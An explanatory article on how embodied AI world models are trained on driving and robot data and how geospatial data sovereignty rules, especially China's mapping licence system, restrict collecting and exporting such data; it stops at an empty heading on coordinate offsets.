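# Geospatial data sovereignty and the national control of embodied AI world models

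## What are embodied AI world models and geospatial data sovereignty?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a drone or a driverless taxi. Developers train many of these systems on video, laser scans and satellite positioning data that vehicles and robots record as they move through real places. These recordings are often geospatial data, meaning data that describes features of the physical world and their location. Many states restrict who may gather such data or take it abroad. Geospatial data sovereignty, the claim behind these restrictions, holds that a state may decide who collects, holds, uses and exports geospatial data about its territory.

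Embodied AI world models and geospatial data sovereignty overlap, for example, when a carmaker sends a test fleet through a foreign city. The carmaker is collecting training data, but the local government may regard the same drive as map-making.

### World models and policies

A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually given the actions taken in it. The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in which they try out actions before taking them, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) recount in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person reaching for a cup, who anticipates its weight and shapes the hand before touching it. This prediction is coarse and hardly pictorial,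 but good enough to guide the hand.

A policy is the part of an embodied AI system that chooses the next action from what the sensors report. The nearest human equivalent is the habit of braking when the brake lights ahead come on. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write both as probabilities, and the difference is easy to see in that form (the upright bar reads "given"):

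- World model: p(future states | current state, planned actions, instruction)
- Policy: p(next actions | current observation, instruction)

A world model predicts the results of actions and a policy chooses actions, so developers can use a world model to improve a policy. They can compare the predicted results of several possible actions, or let the policy practise inside the predictions instead of on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does something similar with a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can take a recorded drive, change what the car did, and see what the model predicts would have happened, such as whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. The model also generates events that the fleet has never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant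 in the road. Waymo presents these as demonstrations and does not report how often the predictions match reality.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. Some apply the term to any system that generates a believable video of what happens next. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that such a system may fail as a world model for a robot if its predictions do not follow from the robot's actions, and Hou and colleagues exclude models that only produce plausible footage. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the sequence of actions is an optional input.

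### Models of how things behave and models of a place

Whether a model is tied to a real location matters for mapping law. *Ground Truth* (Parikh, 2025) distinguishes geotypical models, which represent how the world behaves in general, from geospecific models, which represent the layout of a particular real place. It concludes that robots need both, but Parikh has a commercial interest in that conclusion as senior vice president of engineering at Niantic Spatial, which sells geospecific models.

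In Parikh's examples, a machine that always folds the same garment needs neither kind of model because it repeats a programmed routine. A laundry-folding robot that handles many fabrics and sizes benefits from a geotypical model, which captures how cloth folds and how one object supports another. It doesn't need a map because it stays in one place.

A humanoid robot on a factory floor needs a geotypical model of how things move and collide to do jobs it has not done before. Parikh argues that it also benefits from a prior map, a stored layout of the floor, walls and equipment, particularly if the maker has saved money on sensors and onboard computing. The robot's software compares live sensor readings with this map so that it can focus on whatever differs, such as a person walking past or a machine in motion. Parikh concludes that a general-purpose robot that travels outdoors will almost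 certainly need both kinds of model.

Only the last step bears on national mapping rules, and it is the least supported. Parikh cites no experiment for it, and the same post describes cars that drive without a detailed prior map. Parikh also uses "world model" more broadly than the surveys do. Google Maps, one of Parikh's examples of the geospecific kind, doesn't predict change or take actions as input, so the surveys would not count it as a world model. A claim that "world models" depend on national map data may therefore be true of a stored layout but false of a model that has learned how cloth folds.

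Parikh notes, however, that the same videos, photos and 3D scans can go into either kind. Waymo's early mapping work in Los Angeles is an example. Waymo (2020) mentions hundreds of mannequins outside the shops of the Fashion District, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. The drives that produced a map of those streets also gave the company examples for training its software on lifelike figures in general. A government that restricts the recording therefore restricts both uses, even though only one of them yields a map.

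### Driving with a detailed map, or without one

The dispute over maps is sharpest for self-driving cars. A high-definition (HD) map records lanes, kerbs, signs and signals precisely enough for a machine to drive by, with road geometry at centimetre level. Standard phone maps give a general overview of road layouts, which *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) describes as sufficient for human drivers.

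Making a 3D map usually starts with a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points, most often from a laser scanner (lidar). The scanner sends out pulses of light and times their return. A pulse takes about two microseconds to return from a surface 300 metres away, which is the reach of Waymo's sensors according to Built In's *What Is Waymo*. Repeated in all directions, the measurements form a 3D picture of everything from nearby kerbs to distant vehicles. The points give shape and distance but don't show what each surface is, so map-makers often add camera data to mark out lanes and junctions, as *SD++* (2025) explains.

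Waymo is the best-known company to drive with such a map. In a new area, its staff first manually drive sensor-equipped cars down every street. They turn the scans into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals, and test it before sending it to the fleet. The map may show, for example, that a vehicle approaching a junction from the side has a stop sign. If the car's sensors detect that the vehicle is coming too fast to stop, this gives the car an early warning. When the sensors detect a difference between the road and the map, the car uploads the change for the rest of the fleet. *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Waymo still began each new city with mapping in November 2025. By August 2026 it operated about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous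 driving system* (2026).

HD maps are hard to maintain because people have to annotate and check them by hand and roads keep changing. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this a significant barrier to covering new areas. A car that depends on an HD map also cannot drive where nobody has made one.

Tesla instead uses live perception, in which the car works out the road from its sensors as it goes. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller describes the 2019 event at which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called HD maps "a mistake" because any change to the road would make the system brittle. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier in support of European approval, describes a car with eight cameras and a neural network trained to imitate good human driving. Tesla owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with this system on, supervising it and remaining responsible throughout.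 When Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it kept safety monitors in the cars and limited the cars to a set area. Tesla's mileage is therefore strong evidence that a car can travel widely without an HD map, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without supervision.

Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* makes the same claim for the British company's software, which needs no HD maps. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, says the software has driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without prior tuning for any of them, and that Wayve trained the underlying model on data from over 70 countries.

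A company that gives up HD maps still wants recordings, and probably more of them. Tesla's cars also use satellite positioning, and street video tagged with its position is geospatial data whether or not anyone turns it into a map. Chinese law treats much of this recording as surveying. Many designs fall between relying on HD maps and doing without them, such as online mapping, in which software draws lane lines and crossings from sensor data as the car drives.

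### Why states guarded maps, and what cars changed

States guarded maps long before AI, because detailed maps help armies move through a place or attack it. During the Cold War, the Soviet military secretly mapped American and European cities, recording even the heights of houses and the types of businesses, as Greg Miller (2017) recounts in *The Soviet Military Program that Secretly Mapped the Entire World*. Soviet cartographers also concealed their own territory. Even a classified survey map, reproduced in Baltic Worlds' *The cartographical transition of the former Soviet Union*, omits an air base in Latvia and falsifies the landscape around it. Such secrecy was easier while governments did most of the surveying. Johnson and Scassa (2023) describe in *Who owns the map?* how private companies and volunteers later took over part of the work. Now ordinary cars with cameras, lidar and satellite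 positioning survey the streets without their owners intending it. By 2019, Tesla had gathered over a billion miles of driving data from customers' cars, compared with roughly 10 million for Waymo. States that once supervised a limited number of survey crews now have to decide how to handle the data collected by every new car.

### The wider argument over control of AI

Geospatial data sovereignty is part of a broader argument about how much of AI a country should control. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "sovereignty" in that argument. The closest to the mapping case is the ability of public authorities to regulate what crosses their borders, including information. The paper traces the digital form of this idea to a 2010 Chinese government white paper on the internet. Governments "from Australia to Zimbabwe" now make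 similar demands, according to *Data Sovereignty*. Security has become a common reason for these demands. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that governments are increasingly wary of unrestricted data flows and lists geospatial records as sensitive data, but it notes that many of these governments still rely on foreign cloud providers and AI systems.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, count data as only one of four things a country would need to control, alongside computing power, models, and the values and languages built into them. They put a country's control of its models, M, on a scale from 0 to 1:

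M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}

Here x is spending on models, a is how productively the country spends it, D and C are its data and computing capacities, and θ is how strongly those two capacities reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, a country with complete control of its data but no computing capacity gains nothing from that term. Singh and Sengupta assume this relationship and have not measured it, and their model is about AI in general. It still precisely expresses the main doubt about data controls, which is that data may be worth little to a country that lacks the other inputs.

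### Four means of control

States enforce the claim in four ways, and laws often combine them. A foreign carmaker that wants to train its software on a country's streets could face any of the four.

The first method is to require a licence to collect data. The carmaker may then record the streets in the relevant detail only if it has official permission to survey or works through an organisation that does. China relies heavily on this method.

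Export limits apply once the data exists. Its lawful holder needs approval to send it abroad, often in a reduced form. In November 2026 South Korea announced that Google had removed latitude and longitude coordinates for Korean territory from Google Maps and Google Earth, a condition of the export permit it had received in February. The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps* (2026) lists further terms, including deleting street-level imagery near military sites and using domestic partners. Google risks suspension of the permit if it breaks the terms.

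Data localisation is a rule that data must be stored or processed in the country where it was collected. It often accompanies an export limit, but a rule that only requires a domestic copy may allow another copy to leave the country. Singh and Sengupta point out that a foreign company may still access and manage data stored locally. The carmaker might then turn to in-country training, which means training its model on computers inside the country. It is a separate legal question whether the carmaker could then take home the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and can be copied without the data.

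A ban on foreign equipment blocks the sale of cars, drones or sensors from particular countries or makers, or keeps them out of sensitive sites. Because the ban applies to the machine, a foreign manufacturer loses access however carefully it promises to handle the data, while a domestic competitor may continue to record the same street.

All four can keep a foreign company away from data, but they may not determine who ends up with the technology. Zhang and colleagues expect that countries with the leading world-model infrastructure and data will shape other countries' access to these systems. They also observe that export controls have focused on computing power and, briefly, on model weights, and have largely left out physical-world data. Data controls could determine who gets the technology only if developers needed recordings from the controlled territory in particular, with no adequate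 substitute from elsewhere or from simulation. The state would also have to keep both the recordings and the models trained on them from leaving the country, and its own companies would need the computing power and skill to use what it had kept.

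## What physical-world data does a world model learn from?

Training a driving world model starts with sensor logs, the continuous recordings a car makes of its surroundings and its own movements. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the car's speed and steering as inputs and generates driving video for up to five camera views at once.

### From sensor logs to predictions

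Wayve recorded the driving logs for GAIA-2 in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany between 2019 and 2024, with five or six cameras on each vehicle. Its engineers cut the logs into about 25 million two-second clips, or roughly 14,000 hours. They left a minimum gap between clips to avoid near-duplicates and balanced the collection across combinations of conditions, such as certain weather in certain regions. The data for GAIA-1, the 2023 predecessor, was 4,700 hours of driving in London, according to The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles*.

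Raw video is too bulky to predict pixel by pixel, so a separate network first compresses it into codes, which are short lists of numbers that each summarise a patch of the picture. Twenty-four frames from one GAIA-2 camera hold about 31 million numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and compression reduces them 384-fold to about 81,000. To train the compressor, Wayve has a second network rebuild the frames from the codes and penalises any differences from the originals, such as a missing pedestrian.

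The world model then learns to predict the codes. In its simplest form the task is to estimate:

p(z_{t+1} | z_1 … z_t, a_t)

- z_t is the code for the scene at moment t. In practice it is a whole grid of codes covering every camera.
- z_1 … z_t are the codes for everything up to that moment.
- a_t is the action the car takes at moment t, such as its speed and steering.
- z_{t+1} is the code for the next moment.
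- p is the probability that the model gives to that next code.

The developers know which code really came next, because the car recorded it. They adjust the model to reduce the training loss, a measure of how badly it predicted:

L = −log p(z_{t+1} | z_1 … z_t, a_t), averaged over every moment in every clip

If the model gives the true next code a probability of 0.5, the loss for that moment is about 0.7. If it gives the true code a probability of only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Nobody has to label the video by hand, because the true next code comes from the recording itself.

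GAIA-1 follows this form closely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a network that predicts codes one after another, with an optional decoder that turns them back into video. GAIA-2 uses continuous numbers instead of a fixed list of possible codes, so Wayve trains it with a different loss. The engineers blend the real future codes, x, with random noise, ε, and train the model to estimate the difference between the two:

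L = average of ‖(x − ε) − v̂‖²

Here v̂ is the model's estimate from the blend, the past codes and the actions. A trained model can start from pure noise and work towards a plausible scene in 50 small steps. Only 20% of GAIA-2's training tasks involve predicting the future from the past. In 70% the model generates a scene from scratch, and in 10% it fills in a missing part of the picture.

GAIA-2 represents the car's action with two numbers, speed and curvature (one divided by the radius of the turn). Neither number gives the car's location. The model also receives labels for the country, weather, speed limit, lanes and crossings, but Russell and colleagues list no latitude or longitude among its inputs. Wayve did need locations to prepare the data. It drew boundaries around certain areas and kept every clip from inside them out of training, so that it could test the model on places absent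 from the training data.

### Generating rare events and testing a policy

Once a world model responds to actions, developers can use it to simulate actions too dangerous to try on a road. Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 real video frames to start from, then a command to steer sharply right into oncoming traffic. In the generated video, the car slows as it veers across, and the oncoming vehicle swerves to avoid it. The researchers could also place other vehicles in the scene by specifying 3D boxes, for example to make a car ahead brake suddenly. More simply, developers can keep the car's movements from a real drive and change the weather or time of day.

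These generated clips can serve as extra training data for a policy. To test a policy, developers connect it to the world model in a loop. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy uses that to choose its next action. Wayve built GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, for this kind of testing, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2.

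NVIDIA published a driving simulator of this type in November 2026. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a model that generates up to 11 camera views and a matching lidar scan in 0.4-second steps. Its inputs include a drawing of the road layout, traffic signals and moving objects as each camera would see them, and HD-map geometry for the lidar. NVIDIA trained the model on about 988,000 recordings with an average length of at most 21 seconds. It first trained the model to continue from recorded history and later from the model's own output, because in a long simulation each small error becomes part of the model's next input.

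Waymo's world model learned from both driving data and the general video used to train Genie 3, the model it builds on. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar as well as pictures. It can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, and the company shows examples from Norway and Utah. The simulated lidar is a guess based on the video, but if it is accurate enough, a developer could simulate driving on streets that its own cars have never visited.

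There is less evidence that these simulations improve driving than that they look realistic. NVIDIA measured picture quality, speed and how closely the output followed the inputs, but left the simulator's value for testing driving policies to separate validation. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats as an open question whether realistic video leads to better planning or merely adds training data. Zhang and colleagues warn of a danger in using one model for both training and testing. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test.

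### Robot data and the shortage of recorded actions

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) applies the same method to robots, vehicles and human hands. The model can predict the video that follows from a set of actions, infer the actions behind a video, or act as a policy that generates both together. NVIDIA pre-trained it on a very large pool of video, in which about 139 million clips had usable sound. Only later did it add recordings with actions attached, which came to 61,300 hours:

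- First-person video of people using their hands made up 41,300 hours. Each frame records the position of the head camera and 21 points on each hand.
- Driving made up 10,000 hours, from NVIDIA's own logs.
- Robots made up 5,400 hours, all from openly available datasets.
- Camera movement made up 4,600 hours. NVIDIA took these clips from its ordinary video and used software to estimate how the camera had moved.

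AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, accounts for about 4,400 of the 5,400 robot hours. Most of the robot data used to train a leading American model therefore came from one Chinese company's machines, through a dataset that anyone could use.

Robot recordings are expensive because a person usually has to operate the machine. In teleoperation, that person controls the robot remotely while it records what it sees and does. *A Survey of Datasets Collection and Processing for Embodied Intelligence* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rates human demonstrations as very costly but high in quality, simulated data as cheap but of middling quality, and video from generative models as cheap but lowest in quality. According to the survey, simulation's main weakness is in how objects touch, slip and push back, and more realistic images do not fix that.

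Before training, engineers match the camera images in each recording to the robot's commands by timestamp, usually to within 10 to 30 milliseconds, because a camera may take 10 to 30 pictures a second while the robot's controller issues hundreds of commands. They then convert everything to a common rate, often 10 to 20 steps a second, and cut it into clips of fixed length. Many teams discard failed attempts, but NVIDIA kept some so that its model could also learn what happens when an action goes wrong.

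Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scarcest input for world models is action-labelled interaction data, which pairs what a machine sensed with what it did. Examples include robot movements, teleoperation logs and the sensor streams of a vehicle fleet. Developers have to operate machines in the real world to collect this data because they cannot scrape it from the web. Companies with many machines already in use therefore collect more of it with each new deployment. The brief is a policy analysis and does not measure the shortage, and one of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs. NVIDIA reports only 5,400 robot hours, compared with a video pool of well over 100 million clips, which fits the claim.

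NVIDIA's mix also includes two workarounds for the shortage. Two-thirds of the action data came from human hands instead of robot hands, and software recovered camera movements from ordinary video. But working out a robot's exact actions from video is an unsolved problem, according to Ding and colleagues, because different movements can produce the same pictures.

### How Niantic Spatial models particular places

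All the models so far are geotypical. Niantic Spatial is building a geospecific one, which it calls a large geospatial model. Hayden (2026), in *The Large Geospatial Model Powering Embodied AI at Scale*, sets out three steps:

1. Sensors record an area. They may be on phones, robots, drones, vehicles or satellites, or fixed in place.
2. Software fuses the recordings into one 3D model. It also labels what each small block of space contains, so that a machine can tell a door from a wall.
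3. Machines in the area query the model. A robot sends what it currently sees and receives its position and orientation, along with information about the objects around it.

The robot's recordings then update the 3D model. A second robot arriving later can use what the first one recorded because both share a coordinate system. Hayden argues that world models cannot replace this system because they provide no common coordinates and no lasting record of a place. The system also works where satellite positioning doesn't, which makes it attractive to the company's defence customers.

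Much of what Hayden describes has not been built yet. Niantic Spatial already builds 3D maps from several kinds of sensor and from customers' data, but it does not yet have the planned continuous stream of data from thousands of devices. Hayden gives no number of scans and no accuracy figures. The design is still clearly relevant to mapping law because the system is meant to identify which street a device is viewing, information that a driving world model can work without.

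### The kinds of data compared

In the table below, the cost rating for robot sessions comes from Ding and colleagues. The other costs and the whole last column are inferences from how developers gather and use each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Scale in published examples | Cost to collect | How much of its value depends on the exact place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | About 139 million clips with usable sound in the pool for *Cosmos 3* | Low | Very little |
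| Fleet video with driving actions | About 14,000 hours for GAIA-2 and 10,000 hours in *Cosmos 3* | High for a test fleet, lower when customers' cars record | Little. The country and type of road matter more than the address |
| Teleoperated robot sessions | 130,000 recordings for RT-1, a Google robot system. Open X-Embodiment pools 1.4 million recordings, from 22 types of robot | Very high | Very little |
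| Lidar with vehicle position | About 988,000 recordings, with cameras, for NVIDIA's driving simulator | High, because it needs special sensors | Little for training, nearly all for making maps |
| HD maps | Waymo's 11 US cities | High, because of the upkeep | Nearly all for driving, little when used as a layout for simulation |
| Street-level scans | No total in Hayden | Low for one phone scan, high to combine and refresh many | Nearly all |

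The rows overlap, since a single drive can supply several of these kinds of data, as Waymo's drives in Los Angeles did.

### How performance grows with more data

The largest published test of whether more driving data improves driving models comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Each model received five seconds of history, including the traffic lights, the shape of the road and the positions of nearby road users, but no video. It then predicted the next 11 seconds of movement. All positions were relative to the car.

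The team trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, with seven different amounts of computing. They described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples. A, B, α and β are constants that the team estimated from the results. E is a floor that no amount of data or model size can remove. More data shrinks only the last term, so a developer that adds data without enlarging its model eventually gains very little. The best balance came from increasing model size in proportion to computing power raised to 0.63, and data in proportion to computing power raised to 0.44. Ten times the computing power would therefore call for a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many examples.

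For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to encounter unusual cases.

They then tested the models as drivers in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as training grew. This is good evidence that scale improves driving, but the models, data and computing all grew together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The improvement slowed at the largest sizes, and the team suspects that the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs were responsible.

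Other studies find that the gains flatten much earlier. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained models to imitate recorded drivers and found that improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, compared with the almost 60 million 30-second segments Waymo had. The two studies used different models and simulators, so 20,000 scenes is not a general limit. The kinds of scenes may matter as well as the number. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which used 30,000 hours of driving and found significant gains from including a larger share of rare situations.

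Waymo's team also tested whether a model could learn from other people's driving by removing the Waymo car's own movements from the training data, leaving only those of the road users around it. The models could still predict how the Waymo car would move. Every 10 miles of observing others was as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of the car's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so the rate might be worse for footage from roadside cameras or other companies' vehicles. A model can still learn from the cars a fleet passes, including those whose owners never agreed to supply data.

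These results concern driving. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that robots that handle objects may also need large amounts of data, but they did not test this.

### A 20-second clip from an eight-camera car

Suppose a car has eight cameras that each take 30 pictures a second, and a lidar that completes 10 sweeps a second, the rates in NVIDIA's driving data. Suppose also that it logs its position and its speed and steering once for every picture time. In 20 seconds it records:

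| Record | Calculation | Number in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 8 × 30 × 20 | 4,800 |
| Lidar sweeps | 10 × 20 | 200 |
| Positions | 30 × 20 | 600 |
| Speed and steering readings | 30 × 20 | 600 |

A developer using two-second clips, as Wayve does, would get 10 clips of 480 frames each. At GAIA-2's resolution, the 4,800 frames contain about 6.2 billion numbers, which the model's compression rate would reduce to about 16 million.

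Now suppose that the developer has to delete the coordinates. The frames still show how cyclists behave at a junction, the lidar still gives the shape and distance of every object, and the speed and steering readings don't change. The 600 positions disappear, but the movement between them can remain. *Cosmos 3* represents actions in this way. If T_t is the car's position and orientation at moment t, the action is the change since the previous moment:

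ΔT_t = T_{t−1}⁻¹ T_t

Moving the entire drive to another place multiplies every T by the same transformation, G. The change then becomes (G T_{t−1})⁻¹ (G T_t), where G cancels out, leaving the same ΔT_t. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves forward half a metre between pictures, whether the street is in Shanghai or Stuttgart. Removing the coordinates therefore doesn't remove the training signal for a world model.

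Without the coordinates, the developer can no longer easily combine a drive with an earlier one down the same street, or add it to an HD map. It also cannot draw a boundary on a map and reserve the data recorded inside it for testing, as Wayve did. If it wants the road layout as an input, as in NVIDIA's simulator, it has to save that layout relative to the car before deleting the coordinates.

Deleting the coordinates also doesn't hide the location. The frames may still show street signs and shopfronts. Someone could add up the 599 movements between positions to recover the shape of the route, then look for a matching road on an ordinary map. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a system trained on spatial data may infer sensitive locations that nobody labelled. A government worried about what a clip reveals would have reason to keep restricting it after the coordinates are deleted.

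## How does China's mapping licence system work?

China restricts street footage as well as coordinates. The Ministry of Natural Resources, which oversees mapping, treats filming the street from a car as surveying. The company that handles the footage needs a mapping licence or a partner that has one, and no foreign-invested company can obtain the most important licence for vehicles.

### How filming a street came to count as surveying

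China's Surveying and Mapping Law, revised in 2017, covers much more than making maps. It applies to "measuring, collecting, and describing the shape, size, spatial position, and attributes" of natural features and man-made facilities on the ground, as translated in *Navigating China's Digital Map Regulations*, a guide for the car industry by the law firm Zhong Lun. Read literally, this could include a parking sensor that measures the distance to a wall. The law also applies to processing the results and supplying them to others. An organisation that does any of this work needs a licence covering that kind of work.

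In 2016 China's then national mapping agency classed self-driving maps as a new type of navigation electronic map, which only companies with the matching licence could produce. The rule left a gap, because a test car can record a street without anyone making a map from it. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Brief Comments on the Notice on Promoting the Development of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* that the industry had no settled answer to whether a company could record roads during tests, or whether point clouds and footage of a car's surroundings were surveying data, so each company applied its own reading of the law. The commentary comes from Han Kun, a Chinese law firm that advises carmakers.

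The ministry closed the gap in August 2022 with Notice 1. Notice 139 of July 2024 kept almost the same definition of surveying. In Zhong Lun's translation, surveying includes "the activities of collecting, storing, transmitting, and processing geographic information data" while a car is operating, providing a service or undergoing tests. This data includes images, point clouds, and the coordinates of the car and the road facilities around it. Notice 139 specifies that images include video and any other footage of the surroundings, and it adds road topology, the record of how lanes and roads connect.

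Each of the four activities counts separately. Zhong Lun concludes that a company may need a licence to store or transmit the data even if it never collected any. A cloud provider that hosts a carmaker's footage could need one, for example.

Notice 1 exempts companies that only make, fit or sell sensors and cars, so a lidar manufacturer normally needs no licence. It also exempts people who drive or ride in a car and merely receive driver assistance, and places the licensing duty on the carmaker, service provider or driving-software company that handles the data. This settled an old argument about crowdsourced mapping, in which customers' cars supply the updates. Some in the industry had held that crowdsourcing could not be surveying, because otherwise every private car owner would need a licence. Duan and colleagues think the rule helps crowdsourcing because it leaves car owners free of that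 duty. They also advised companies that had already recorded roads without a licence to delete the recordings or entrust them to a licence holder.

The legal penalty for unlicensed surveying is confiscation of the results and a fine of one to two times the agreed fee. A foreign organisation that surveys without approval faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (roughly $14,000 to $140,000), and the authorities may expel the people involved. These fines are small for a carmaker, but losing the data could cost it far more. Zhong Lun warns that serious cases can also lead to prosecution under anti-espionage law.

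### The classes of licence and the bar on foreign investment

China divides surveying into ten licence classes, from geodesy (the precise measurement of positions on the Earth) to property boundaries. The table shows the classes most relevant to vehicles and robots.

| Licence class | What it is for | Open to foreign-invested firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation electronic maps | Collecting data for navigation maps and making them, including HD maps | No |
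| Ground mobile measurement, a branch of geographic information system (GIS) engineering | Surveying from a moving vehicle | No |
| Other branches of GIS engineering | Building and running geographic databases and software | Yes |
| Aerial photography for surveying | Surveying from aircraft and drones | No |
| Geodesy | Precise positioning, including satellite base stations | No |
| Internet map services | Offering approved maps online | Yes, with limits |

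China's negative list names the activities that are closed or restricted to foreign investors. Zhong Lun cites the 2024 edition, which forbids foreign investment in making navigation electronic maps and in several other kinds of mapping, including true 3D maps. The ban covers joint ventures with Chinese partners as well as wholly foreign-owned companies, so a foreign carmaker cannot avoid it by taking a smaller share.

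The rules also limit foreign influence over Chinese licence holders. Under the 2021 list, a Chinese company with a licence in a closed class needed official approval to list its shares abroad, and foreign investors could not take part in running it.

Foreign investors may enter the internet map business, but only as distributors. A company licensed only to distribute maps cannot collect data or compile maps, and has to use maps the government has approved. It also needs a separate licence to provide content online, and in most of the country foreign investors can own at most 50% of a company with that licence.

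Every applicant for a surveying licence must be a legal entity with suitable technical staff and equipment, quality controls, and systems for keeping data secure and secret. The navigation licence exists only at Grade A, the highest grade, and Duan and colleagues describe it as very hard for a car company to obtain. Reuters' *China says automakers must have licences for mapping data in smart cars* (2022) reported that more than 20 companies were licensed in September 2022. It named two of them, the search company Baidu and NavInfo, a map-maker backed by the internet company Tencent.

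Surveying licences last five years. The current grading standards date from 2021, so the first licences issued under them come up for renewal in 2026. Renewal also matters to carmakers, because a carmaker whose partner lost its licence could not lawfully keep recording until it found another licensed partner.

Before Notice 139, many companies handled car data for navigation under a GIS engineering licence, which is easier to get, according to a commentary on the notice by Duan, Wang and Zuo, also of Han Kun. Notice 139 made this hard to defend by classing basic maps, maps for driver assistance, HD maps and maps for autonomous driving as navigation electronic maps. The category therefore extends well beyond maps for robotaxis. The Nanjing planning bureau's *Provisions on the Management of HD Maps for Intelligent Connected Vehicles (Trial)* apply it to maps for Level 2 systems, in which the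 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

### Sham partnerships and the rule on direct transfer

A company without a licence may still have its cars record streets if it entrusts the surveying to a licence holder. Notice 1 did not specify how much of the work the licence holder had to do. Duan and colleagues describe the result as cooperation in name only, in which a carmaker signed an agreement with a licence holder but kept access to the data. The footage might still go to the carmaker's own servers.

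Article 5 of Notice 139 requires data that cars collect for navigation-related activities, or for making and updating maps, to go directly from the car to a company with the navigation licence. That company must manage the data, which "shall not be accessed by other entities or individuals". On its face, the rule stops a carmaker from viewing raw footage from cars it built and sold.

Lawyers disagree about how far these rules extend, which matters for AI. Zhong Lun reads them broadly. It says that driving software needs map data for training and that processing such data may itself be surveying, so developers usually have to work with a navigation licence holder. Duan and colleagues read the rules more narrowly. They say that some processing of car data is unrelated to navigation or map-making and may instead fall under internet map services, so the licence required depends on how the data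 flows through the whole project.

A developer that wants 10,000 clips of pedestrians to train a detector would need some licensed arrangement on either reading of Article 5. On the broad reading, it has to work through a licence holder because the clips are images of streets. On the narrower reading, it could argue that Article 5 does not apply because nobody will navigate with the clips, but Notice 139's definition of surveying would still cover them. Duan and colleagues do not say whether training counts as a navigation-related activity, and the wording of Article 5 does not settle it.

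The direct-transfer rule also does not specify who owns the data. In *Research on Strengthen the Supervision and Administration of Geographic Information Security*, a 2026 paper from the National Geomatics Center of China, Li calls for the authorities to clarify who owns what driverless vehicles record. A carmaker could therefore pay for the cars and sensors but be unable to open the files and unsure whether it owns them.

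Duan and colleagues conclude that Notice 139 adds no requirements to earlier law, and they did not expect a wave of enforcement. Li writes that illegal collection through new technologies such as autonomous driving has occurred frequently in recent years, but gives no count.

### The case of October 2024

On 16 October 2024 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about a mapping partnership on its WeChat account. According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues, lawyers writing for *China Law Insight*, the article was titled *The Secret Mapping and the Hidden Leaks* and drew particular attention in the car industry.

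According to Zhong Lun's summary of the case, a foreign company, "A", worked with a Chinese company, "B", that had the necessary surveying licence. The project was supposed to be research on autonomous driving, but according to the ministry, its real purpose was to get around the ban on foreign organisations surveying directly. B let A control and transfer sensitive data, which the authorities later found contained state secrets. Both companies and the individuals responsible faced legal consequences.

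The ministry's account does not name either company, so outsiders cannot check what the secrets were or whether the research was a pretext. But the case shows that working with a licensed partner does not always protect a foreign developer from enforcement. B had the right licence, and the authorities still acted against both companies because of who controlled the data.

Under the law on state secrets, foreign entities need approval from the natural resources authorities to access surveying results that contain secrets, even inside China. Zhong Lun notes that this covers foreign-invested companies registered in China, including joint ventures. A joint-venture carmaker could therefore break the rules by opening a file of such results in its own Shanghai office without approval. Sending data abroad requires further approvals.

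### The coordinate offset

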